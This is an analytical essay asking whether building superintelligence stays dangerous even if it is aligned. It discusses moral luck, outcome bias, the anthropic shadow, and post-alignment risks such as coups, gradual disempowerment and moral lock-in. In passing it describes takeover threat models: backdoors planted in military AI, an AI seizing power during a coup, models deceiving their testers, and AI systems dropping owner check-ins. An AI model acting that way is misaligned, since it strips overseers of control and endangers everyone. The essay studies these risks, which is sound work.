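# Is building superintelligence as dangerous even if it turns out safe, and why does the number of chances to halt matter?

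## What the claim says and what it could mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly surpasses the best humans at almost every mental task. The best-known worry is that it would turn against people. A less familiar claim is that building superintelligence would be equally dangerous even if it turned out safe. Because this claim is conditional, someone can accept it whether or not they expect the system to be safe. If a safe result would not remove the danger, then it matters a lot how many chances people have to stop before building superintelligence, and how many of those chances they keep.

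Definitions of superintelligence differ in their details. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on the technical side for two decades and now wants a worldwide halt. Its introductory essay, *The Problem*, requires that the AI substantially surpass humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, adds that the system can act in the physical world. A program that only proves theorems, however well, would meet neither definition.

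As of late November 2026, experts do not agree that any existing system qualifies as superintelligence. On 20 November a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still cannot drive in all conditions. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported on it three days later in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. There is less dispute that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says it hands more and more of its development work to AI agents, though according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* no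 AI has yet developed its own successor without people.

A system is aligned in a weaker sense if it reliably pursues what the people it answers to intend, and in a more demanding sense if it pursues values those people would endorse after reflection. The difference matters here because a system that faithfully does what a tyrant intends is aligned in the weaker sense. MIRI uses something close to the weaker sense, and splits the problem into picking the right goal and getting any chosen goal into the system at all.

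In the claim, "turns out safe" means only that the system, once it exists, does not itself turn against people. It doesn't cover what people do with the system. If "safe" meant that nothing terrible follows, the claim would contradict itself by adding that terrible things may follow. Nielsen uses the term "AI control fallacy" for confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it.

A system is corrigible if the people in charge can still correct it, change its goals or shut it down once it exists. Lock-in means that nobody can any longer change some state of affairs, such as which values prevail or who rules.

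The threshold is the level of capability past which humans could no longer reliably stop or reverse what AI systems do. MIRI places it at the arrival of superintelligence, but it could come earlier. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the catastrophe in the book's central story comes from AIs not far beyond human level. Nobody can see the threshold in advance. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents a treaty proposal, gives this as the reason to stop soon instead of going right up to it.

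A halt is any deliberate stop to the growth of AI capability, by one developer or by all of them, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. A chance to halt is a point before the threshold at which someone able to stop could do so, with some reason and some means to do it. A company that gets an alarming test result between two training runs has a chance to halt its own work but not anyone else's, and MIRI notes that a cautious project that stops does nothing to hold back an incautious one. MIRI therefore wants governments to first build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development worldwide once someone decides to. This requires knowing who the relevant developers are, tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling beforehand who gives the order. An off switch does not halt anything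 by itself, but it creates chances to halt at moments when people would otherwise have a reason to stop and no means to do it.

### Four readings

"Equally dangerous even if it turns out safe" can mean at least four things, and evidence for or against one is often irrelevant to the others.

The claim can be about the risk people took. The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Even if the car lands safely, the passengers ran a 1% risk, because the risk is the probability of catastrophe given what was known at the time of the decision. Read this way, the claim is about how to judge the decision to build superintelligence and doesn't cover how dangerous the world is afterwards.

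The claim can also be about dangers that remain even if the system is aligned. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, lists several, including misuse, AI-enabled coups, permanent mass unemployment, moral error, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any takeover. He argues that leaving even one of these problems unsolved could make the future catastrophically bad. One commenter objected that the list is much shorter if alignment is meant in the demanding sense. A superintelligence that really shared your values would handle problems such as unemployment and coups in whatever way you would find best, the commenter argued, so the only open question is whose values go into it. Dickens accepted this reasoning but replied that power-hungry people would win the contest over whose values to use, and that he knew of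 no way to prevent this other than not building the system. Much of the apparent disagreement about the dangers is therefore about who ends up in charge.

On another reading, a safe superintelligence is dangerous because it leads to unsafe ones. Connor Leahy argues in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026) that a controllable system is much harder to build than an uncontrolled one and lies on the same technical path, so whoever works out how to build a controllable system has already worked out how to build an uncontrolled one. His argument covers two situations. In one, a project accidentally builds an unsafe system on the way, which is ordinary misalignment, since nothing has "turned out safe". In the other, the project succeeds, and then a departing employee or a reader of its papers builds the unsafe version. Only the second situation supports the claim that danger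 persists after success.

Finally, the claim can mean that building superintelligence ends the chances to halt, whether or not it turns out safe. Dickens sketches an argument for this. An aligned superintelligence either has locked-in values or is corrigible. If its values are locked in, nobody can change course, including the people who chose the values. If it is corrigible, the people in charge can change course, but everyone else depends on them, and the first person to get access might use the system to take over the world. Another commenter called this a false dichotomy because a system could refuse to help with power grabs and still accept changes to its values through a legitimate process in which many parties sign off. That would leave a chance to correct mistakes after superintelligence is built. Dickens answered that the refusal is itself a locked-in value, and that the designers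 have only one try to get it right. The commenter who expected alignment to settle most of the list added that a corrigible system that must keep checking with its owner will lose to one that doesn't have to, so owners under pressure will switch to systems that don't check.

On this last reading, the loss is one of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The claim then means that a society that can no longer stop a benevolent system has lost the same choices as one that can no longer stop a hostile system. The society with the benevolent system needs those choices far less, however.

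### The danger as a sum

A little algebra shows how much the word "equally" demands. Let p be the probability that the superintelligence is misaligned, M the loss if it is, and A the expected loss if it is aligned. The danger before anyone knows the outcome is

D = pM + (1 − p)A

Suppose p = 0.2 and M = 1, where 1 stands for the loss of everything, such as human extinction. Suppose also that A = 0.1, which could be a one-in-ten chance of losing everything through misuse or a coup. Then D = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If alignment succeeds, the misalignment term drops out and the remaining danger falls by almost two thirds, to A = 0.1.

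In general the fall is D − A = p(M − A). With p above zero, this is zero only if A = M, that is, only if an aligned superintelligence is as bad in expectation as a misaligned one. (With p at zero nothing falls, but only because there was no misalignment risk to remove.) Keeping p = 0.2 and M = 1:

| Expected loss if aligned (A) | Danger before the outcome (D) | Danger once alignment has succeeded | Fall |
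|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The strict claim is that the danger does not fall at all when the system turns out aligned. This is very demanding. Problems that remain under an aligned system raise A, but they would have to make catastrophe as certain, and as complete, as it would be under a system whose goal is to get people out of the way. The argument that unsafe systems could come later is the closest to meeting this standard, since it allows for a misaligned superintelligence even after an aligned one is built. Even then, A reaches M only if the later unsafe system is practically certain to appear and the earlier safe one is no help against it. The reading about the risk people took does not need A to be large. On that reading, 0.28 is the right figure for judging the decision, and 0.10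 is still the figure for the risk ahead.

The weak claim is that A is too large to accept, whatever M is. More people defend this claim, and it is far easier to defend, but it needs a standard for "too large". Häggström discusses one candidate, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", which is the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If the 0.1 in the example is a 10% chance of extinction, it is five times Aaronson's limit, and he would have reason to stop even if alignment were guaranteed. So the weak claim can hold in a case where the strict claim is false.

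The formula simplifies alignment to yes or no, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as a matter of degree and warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may still cause a catastrophe. Such an AI belongs with M in the formula, however well it behaved in testing. A also includes only harm, so it omits what an aligned superintelligence would do for people and what happens to them if nobody builds one. The values above are illustrations, and nobody has measured A.

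### Who holds which reading

Nielsen comes nearest to the strict claim. He argues that the existence of superintelligence is the problem, "regardless of the alignment of single systems", because deep understanding of nature gives the power to destroy along with the power to cure, and because others will build unrestricted versions. This argument combines the remaining dangers with the spread of unsafe systems. At one point he writes that if the destructive power is great enough, it does not matter whether humans control the systems. But he grants that alignment work reduces certain kinds of risk, which implies that A is smaller than M. Overall, his view looks like a strong version of the weak claim.

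Dickens also defends the weak claim, citing both the remaining dangers and the loss of later choices. He still thinks alignment matters, because he thinks misalignment would kill people first. Leahy argues from the spread of unsafe systems and concludes that a global ban with powerful enforcement has to come before any attempt to build a safe superintelligence. Häggström argues from the risk people take when they build superintelligence, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages at present.

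MIRI wants a halt as much as anyone, but its argument hardly relies on a large A. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene, nearly all of it from misaligned systems, and wants progress halted until superintelligence "can be made alignable". That condition makes sense only if alignment would greatly reduce the danger. With p = 0.9 and the other values as before, D is 0.91 and falls to 0.10 if alignment succeeds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who are governance researchers at MIRI, name geopolitical instability and misuse alongside misalignment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and propose holding development back until it can proceed without any of the three.

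Part of the claim also has support from inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he also called it lazy thinking to say that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only challenge is making it safe. His worry is closest to the loss of any chance to halt, although he still wants to build the technology.

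The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the other side. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and argues that a successful launch would reduce many other threats to people now alive. For him, a small A does not settle the question, because the patient who refuses surgery also dies. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Both judge the decision by the risk before the outcome is known, but they disagree about how much risk the benefits can justify.

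## Whether a good outcome lowers the risk that was taken

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver who would risk his passengers' lives to save five minutes is reckless even if the car lands safely. By the same reasoning, gambling with everyone's lives by building superintelligence is no less reckless if it turns out well.

The comparison isn't exact, as Häggström points out. The passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, and it could kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asks his passengers for permission, while AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström thinks each difference gives the companies more reason for restraint than the driver has. The lack of consent is the clearest such reason. Not knowing the odds could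 support either more restraint or less, because the true risk could be far above or far below anyone's estimate, and because people could then learn something about it from a safe result.

He also gives a real precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project tested the first atomic bomb anyway, in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge still took a risk because they did not know that then.

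Not every gamble of this kind is reckless. Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of catastrophe, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of starting one by crossing the street. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but does not think it rules the gamble out, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. A gamble is therefore reckless only if the risk was large enough, given what people knew when they took it.

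### Moral luck and consent

Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of moral luck, a topic Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel established in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel started from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control, and pointed out that people routinely violate it when they judge others. If two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement and only one hits and kills a pedestrian, that driver faces a charge of manslaughter and most people blame him far more, even though the difference is luck. Nagel did not dismiss this as a mistake, because he thought the outcome partly determines what a person has done, but he saw no easy way to reconcile it with the principle of control.

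Williams comes closer to defending the gambler. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Whether the choice was justified depends on whether he becomes a great painter, which he can't know when he leaves. Someone could defend the builders of a safe superintelligence in the same way. But Williams added that success might not justify the choice to the people who suffered from it, who could still have good grounds to reproach the painter. The builders could face a similar reproach, since most of the people they put at risk had no part in the project.

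The philosopher Michael Zimmerman later suggested that both intuitions can be kept, because the two drivers are equally blameworthy but the unlucky one is to blame for more things, including a death. If he is right, builders who succeed are as reckless and as blameworthy as builders who fail, but the two cases are not equally bad, because the successful builders are to blame for far fewer things.

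Philosophers also disagree about whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them if the harm never happens. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Others reply that people are no worse off if nothing happens. Under either view, people who didn't consent to the risk have a complaint. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out.

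Consent is harder to define for a whole planet. Häggström notes that if everyone had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, but that anything less would not be informed consent in the medical sense, because individuals couldn't opt out. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds that even if the companies' plans succeed, they will probably upend the labour market and much of the rest of society, and that doing this without democratic consent looks like an injustice.

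### How people judge gambles that pay off

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but those seven had shown the bias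 too.

Twenty students is a tiny sample, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96.

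Most participants thought that the outcome should count, which is roughly the attitude Nagel described. So judging the decision by its outcome was not simply a mistake they would disown if someone pointed it out. Still, the question was about the quality of the decision, and the participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. It's hard to see how the patient's death could make the earlier reasoning worse.

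Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments shows that good luck can lead people to trust someone who reasoned poorly. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other, the "mystery deck". In one version, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. This was a mistake, because the red card suggested that the mystery deck held more red cards than black, but the classmate won again anyway. In another version, the first card was black, so switching made sense, but the classmate lost again. After the two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

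The bias also works against people who decline a gamble. In an experiment with roulette bets, students gave lower ratings to someone who had turned down a bet if they learned that the bet would have won. A government that halts its own AI projects could face the same judgement if a rival builds superintelligence and nothing goes wrong.

Near misses, where chance averts a failure, are a harder test because they contain a visible warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. The lucky managers got about the same ratings as the successful ones. In further studies, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered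 their estimate of the probability of failure. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that this happens when people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

None of these experiments was about AI or extinction, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be there. But extinction makes the problem worse in one respect. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and after an extinction nobody would be left to set one up. People could therefore fully review the decision to build superintelligence in hindsight only if enough of them survived it, and the survivors would be inclined to approve. This is a strong reason to review the decision beforehand.

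### What a safe result teaches

Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate uses of outcomes. One is as evidence of what the decision-maker knew. If a company builds a safe superintelligence, outsiders have some reason to think the company had good private grounds for confidence. Häggström would want to see those grounds earlier, since he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

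An outcome can also teach people about the odds of similar decisions. Suppose it is equally likely that every build of a superintelligence carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that every build carries a 1% risk. Before the first build, the risk is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255, or 25.5%.

Now suppose that the first build turns out safe. This had a probability of 0.99 on the low-risk hypothesis and only 0.5 on the high-risk one, so the low-risk hypothesis gains. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis falls from one half to

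(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.336.

The risk of a second, comparable build is then 0.336 × 0.5 + 0.664 × 0.01 ≈ 0.174, or 17.4%.

In hindsight, 17.4% is also the best estimate of the risk the builders took the first time, so a good outcome does lower the estimate of that risk. But the decision to build should still be judged by the 25.5% estimate, because nobody had the new evidence at the time.

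Surviving a game of Russian roulette reveals nothing about the risk if everyone has already inspected the revolver. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before every shot, the risk is one in six each time, however many shots the player has survived. The same is true of the taxi example, which fixes the risk at 1%. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy, 2023), an essay written with the lawyer Tam Hunt, compares even safety-minded AI development to playing with a live round in almost every chamber. (Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison and prefers one with risky surgery.) But nobody knows the risk from superintelligence, so a safe outcome would be evidence about it. If someone thought the risk was equally likely to be five in six or 1%, a single safe superintelligence would cut the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 14%. On the essay's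 view, however, a few safe years would be weak evidence, because it holds that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle and counts the risk over every future decade.

The update also assumes that the next build resembles the last. Häggström thinks that released models have caused no society-scale disaster mostly because they aren't yet capable enough. If so, their record is little evidence about how safe superintelligence would be. Likewise, one safe superintelligence would be weaker evidence about a more capable one, or about one that a different developer built by other methods.

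Learning about the risk by building is also dangerous. In the example, five safe builds in a row would lower the estimated risk to 2.6%, but before the first build, the chance that all five will be safe is only 49%.

### The anthropic shadow

Everyone who looks back on the building of the first superintelligence will have survived it, however dangerous it was, because an extinction would leave nobody to look back. This raises the question of whether survivors can learn anything about the danger from having survived.

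Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in a 2010 paper on hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and called it the anthropic shadow. They argued that people who estimate the rate of such catastrophes from the historical record will get too low a number, because the worst ones leave nobody to record them. Suppose a catastrophe had probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity had probability Q of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the probability that it happened is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 this is about 9%, even though the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening. With Q = 0, survivors would never find it in their past. Someone could similarly argue that survivors of the first superintelligence should keep their estimate at 25.5%, since they could not have observed any other outcome.

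The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that people can't discover in their own past an event that would have wiped out life on Earth, but he denies that this biases their estimates as survivorship bias does. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have lived to observe a hit, but he has an excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival was much more likely if they did. In the same way, a safe build is evidence of low risk, because it is more likely if the risk is low. The 9% in the 2010 model is consistent with this, because that figure was calculated for a given P, whereas the survivors of a build are trying to find out what P was.

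The reply seems right if Earth is the only planet that matters to the calculation. It is less secure if the universe contains a vast number of planets like Earth, because some survivors will then exist whatever the risk is. In that case, whether our own survival is still evidence about the risk depends on contested rules for reasoning about which observer we are.

In practice, survivors would know how the build went as well as that they survived. Suppose the high-risk hypothesis gives a build a 50% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of a near miss and a 10% chance of going smoothly, while the low-risk hypothesis gives chances of 1%, 4% and 95%.

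| What people know about the first build | Risk of the next build if survival is evidence | Risk of the next build if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they survived | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| It was a near miss | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| It went smoothly | 5.7% | 9.5% |

With these made-up numbers, how the build went affects the risk estimate much more than the dispute about the anthropic shadow does. A near miss almost doubles the original estimate even though everyone survives. If people rated the near miss as a plain success, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did when they judged the project managers, they would put the risk of the next build at 5.7% instead of 45.5%.

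### Learning before the build

If the decision to build should be judged on what people knew at the time, alignment work matters a great deal, because it can change both the risk and what people know about it. Suppose a perfect test could show in advance which of the two hypotheses was true, and people would build only if the risk was 1%. They would build half the time, and the overall risk would fall from 25.5% to 0.5%. Real tests are far from perfect. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might deceive its testers. Both are reasons to distrust a reassuring test result and to want better methods before anyone builds.

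A reckless decision also does not make the future after it equally dangerous. Once the taxi has landed, its passengers no longer face the 1% risk. After a safe launch, the remaining risk is A, the expected loss under an aligned superintelligence. The launch gives little evidence of how large A is, because A depends mostly on what people then do with the system and what else they build.

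## Dangers that remain when a superintelligence is aligned

How people use an aligned superintelligence depends first on whether anyone can still change its goals. Michael Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that there is grave danger either way.

Dickens thinks his dilemma between locked-in values and corrigibility defeats the plan to build an aligned superintelligence first and use its help to answer the hard moral questions afterwards. Some people who expect superintelligence hope for such a Long Reflection, an unhurried period in which humanity works out what is good before it commits itself to anything permanent. But if the system's values are locked in, its designers have to settle the relevant questions of moral philosophy before they build it. If it is corrigible, people can change its goals as they learn more, but they then need protection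 against a power grab by whoever gets access first. Giving everyone access would let some people use it to do enormous harm. A Long Reflection would therefore also need impartial governance that nobody could hijack, and people would have to arrange all of this before the system exists.

By default, Dickens expects the opposite of impartial governance, with a few company or government leaders holding dictatorial control over advanced AI.

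The requirement to settle moral philosophy first is a little too strong, because designers could lock in a method for finding answers instead of the answers. The method Dickens likes best for a locked-in system is coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then pursues that. But the designers would still have to choose whose wishes count and how to combine them, and nobody could revise those choices. Dickens adds that no AI developer is working on how to implement this method.

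### A design in the middle

The commenter who called this a false dichotomy wanted a system that refuses to help with power grabs but is otherwise corrigible to society as a whole rather than to any one user.

This is much like a constitution that is hard to amend, and it has the same weakness. If the stakeholders can vote to remove the ban on power grabs, a group that bribes, threatens or replaces enough of them can gain control of the superintelligence. If they can't, the ban is permanent, along with any mistakes in how the designers defined it. The designers would also have to specify what counts as legitimate in situations nobody has seen yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President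 orders something that might be unconstitutional, the designers would need to have settled how confident the AI has to be before it refuses.

Dickens replies that the refusal is itself a locked-in value, and he supports this with an argument from the alignment researcher Max Harms. Harms thinks pure corrigibility is a safer target for designers than any set of values, because a system that is slightly less corrigible than intended fails gracefully, while one with slightly wrong values could be catastrophic. Harms is mostly worried about extinction, but Dickens applies the same reasoning to a future that is permanently bad or just mediocre.

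The middle design still seems like an improvement. Designers would have to settle some rules about who may change what, which is much less than a complete moral theory, and people have written such rules tolerably well before. But human constitutions also survive bad drafting because courts reinterpret them and, in the worst case, people replace them. A superintelligence that enforced its founding rules exactly would remove that last resort. So the design probably lowers the danger on both sides of the dilemma without eliminating either. Even the commenter who proposed it doesn't think it is ready, and would like AI development to pause or slow down significantly.

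### A contest over whose values count

Another commenter thinks owners under pressure will abandon corrigible systems and expects the dilemma to resolve itself. In this view, the first system to act on its owners' values without checking in will prevent anyone from building a rival, if it is far enough ahead. If several such systems are evenly matched, the commenter expects a "value handshake", in which they agree to pursue a compromise between their goals and act as one from then on.

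Either way, the world ends up with something like a single system that does what certain people would want on reflection. The system solves every problem on Dickens's list for those people, leaving only a struggle over who those people will be. The commenter compares this struggle to getting the right person elected president, with much higher stakes, and thinks it is very difficult but not conceptually confusing.

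Dickens expects the power-hungry to win and gives good people "basically zero chance" of doing so. He suspects that seeking absolute power is incompatible with being a good person. He says the result might be better than extinction, but it could also be worse if vindictive winners decided to torture their enemies forever.

Dickens doesn't give much of an argument for the zero. The zero is most plausible for a sudden contest that one person or faction wins outright, since people who badly want power are more likely to enter such a contest and to do whatever winning requires. It is less plausible if many parties still have some bargaining power. In a value handshake, even a weak party gets something, and a weak party that cared above all about preventing torture might be able to trade everything else for that. Dickens's wording allows for this, because his claim is about situations with extreme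 imbalances of power. So a lot depends on how unequal people's power is when superintelligence arrives, and on how much AI has already changed that.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to put down uprisings and officials to run the state, and they can abandon him if they are unhappy enough. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence. If drones and robots do the work of soldiers and police, and software does the work of officials, a ruler needs only systems that follow orders. The equipment might also be inconspicuous. Forethought estimates that one deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

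Such a takeover could start in several ways. A leader already in office could use automated forces to stay in power, which is known as a self-coup. People at the company that builds a military's AI could hide instructions or a backdoor in it, or a foreign enemy could hack it. If AI makes industry grow fast enough, a company at the technological frontier could build its own army.

Power can also concentrate legally. If AI does most of the work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and people without either can no longer work their way up. A country or company with a small lead could use it to secure scarce minerals, sites for power generation or resources in space before others see their value. If growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead also grows in percentage terms, even when everyone follows the same growth path.

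Alignment in the weaker sense doesn't prevent any of this and in some ways makes it easier. People who used a misaligned system to seize power would risk the system keeping that power for itself, and an aligned system removes that risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that a successful coup of this kind would be some evidence that alignment was working.

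The same commenter thinks that an attempted coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have people control it at the same time. If that's right, some of the danger from coups belongs in the misalignment term of the formula, pM, and successful alignment would remove that part. The danger from plotters whose systems do obey them belongs in A.

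The danger could also arrive before superintelligence does. Forethought expects that AI could take over more easily with the help of willing people who already hold some power than alone, so a human seizure of power could require less capable AI than an AI takeover would. If it succeeded, the people who seized power would control a later, aligned superintelligence, and the rest of the world would have no good way to ask it to restore the balance of power.

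Forethought suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping the best AI available to many parties, and training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme power-seeking even when it is legal. The first two make a monopoly less likely. Only the third, which is the middle design again, would still help if there were just one superintelligence. This defence works only if the people who train the system want it to, and they are among the people it is supposed to restrain.

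### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if AI never makes a sudden jump in ability or attempts a takeover.

They start from the premise that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions cannot function without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers, so both have to keep those people at least somewhat content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

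AI that is better and cheaper than human workers would remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company replaces its staff and then its managers, because rivals that do so would otherwise outcompete it. Wages fall as a share of income, so people have less influence as customers. The state comes to depend mainly on taxes on AI profits, and then has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, and gives states much more influence over what people think and do, which makes it harder for people to organise in response. Losing influence in one area thus speeds up its loss in others. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it, and many may make people better off at the time.

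Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent humanity's gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is about as pessimistic. It treats this as a problem that would remain even if humanity survived the more sudden threats, and calls all the known ways of dealing with it horrible.

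One reply is that people would notice and object. If AI systems are honest with the people they work for, advisers smarter than any human would warn them where events are heading, and voters could change course while they still have votes. People could also share in the profits through index funds or taxes on AI. These measures would probably keep people fed, since a tiny fraction of a much larger economy would be enough, but it's less clear that they would keep people in charge. A tax on AI helps citizens only as long as the state passes the money on, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would. Shares depend on someone continuing to enforce the property rights of owners who contribute nothing else.

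In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological objection. He complains that such scenarios are technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", though history offers plenty of examples of people who fought over new technologies, regulated them or refused them. He borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

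Jedlička also points out that people react to expectations as well as events, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. If enough people come to believe that AI is about to make them powerless, they may revolt long before it could do so. He calls such a break a social singularity, which could come without a technological one.

This is a good objection to the picture of a smooth decline, and a public backlash could create a chance to halt. But it doesn't show that the people who resist will win. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and the outcome of a revolution has often depended on whether soldiers would shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away these kinds of leverage, so resistance is much more promising early than late. Jedlička himself doesn't predict a good outcome. He argues that more futures are possible than the scenarios allow for, including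 violent ones.

The argument about gradual disempowerment also applies less well to a single superintelligence that is aligned in the more demanding sense, pursuing what humanity as a whole would endorse after reflection. Such a system would foresee the process and stop it, or at least tell everyone. The argument is strongest when alignment means that each system does roughly what its developer or owner wants, which is the kind of alignment Kulveit and colleagues call insufficient.

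### Lasting moral error

Even if power stays widely shared, people could use an aligned superintelligence to make a terrible mistake permanent. Societies have corrected many of their worst practices, partly because no ruler or generation lasts forever and supporters eventually lose their conviction. Forethought lists ways AI could prevent such corrections. Religions and constitutions have survived for centuries because people can copy a text unchanged, and AI might let people copy an entire regime the same way, including its values and loyal officials. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. Parents could alter their children's minds to make certain beliefs hard to give up.

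The treatment of digital minds may be the most important example. A digital mind is an AI system that has experiences or interests of its own, if such systems are possible. Nobody knows what it takes for a computer to be conscious, so people may build huge numbers of digital minds without knowing or agreeing that they have. Some questions about these minds have no human parallel, such as what counts as death for a being that can split into several copies or be restored from a file after deletion, and whether the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies count a thousand times.

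Companies will also have reasons to shape the evidence about whether AI systems are sentient. Some customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. But developers would avoid trouble by training systems to deny that they are sentient or to say they enjoy serving. Forethought compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers breed to grow as fast as possible and keep in vast numbers.

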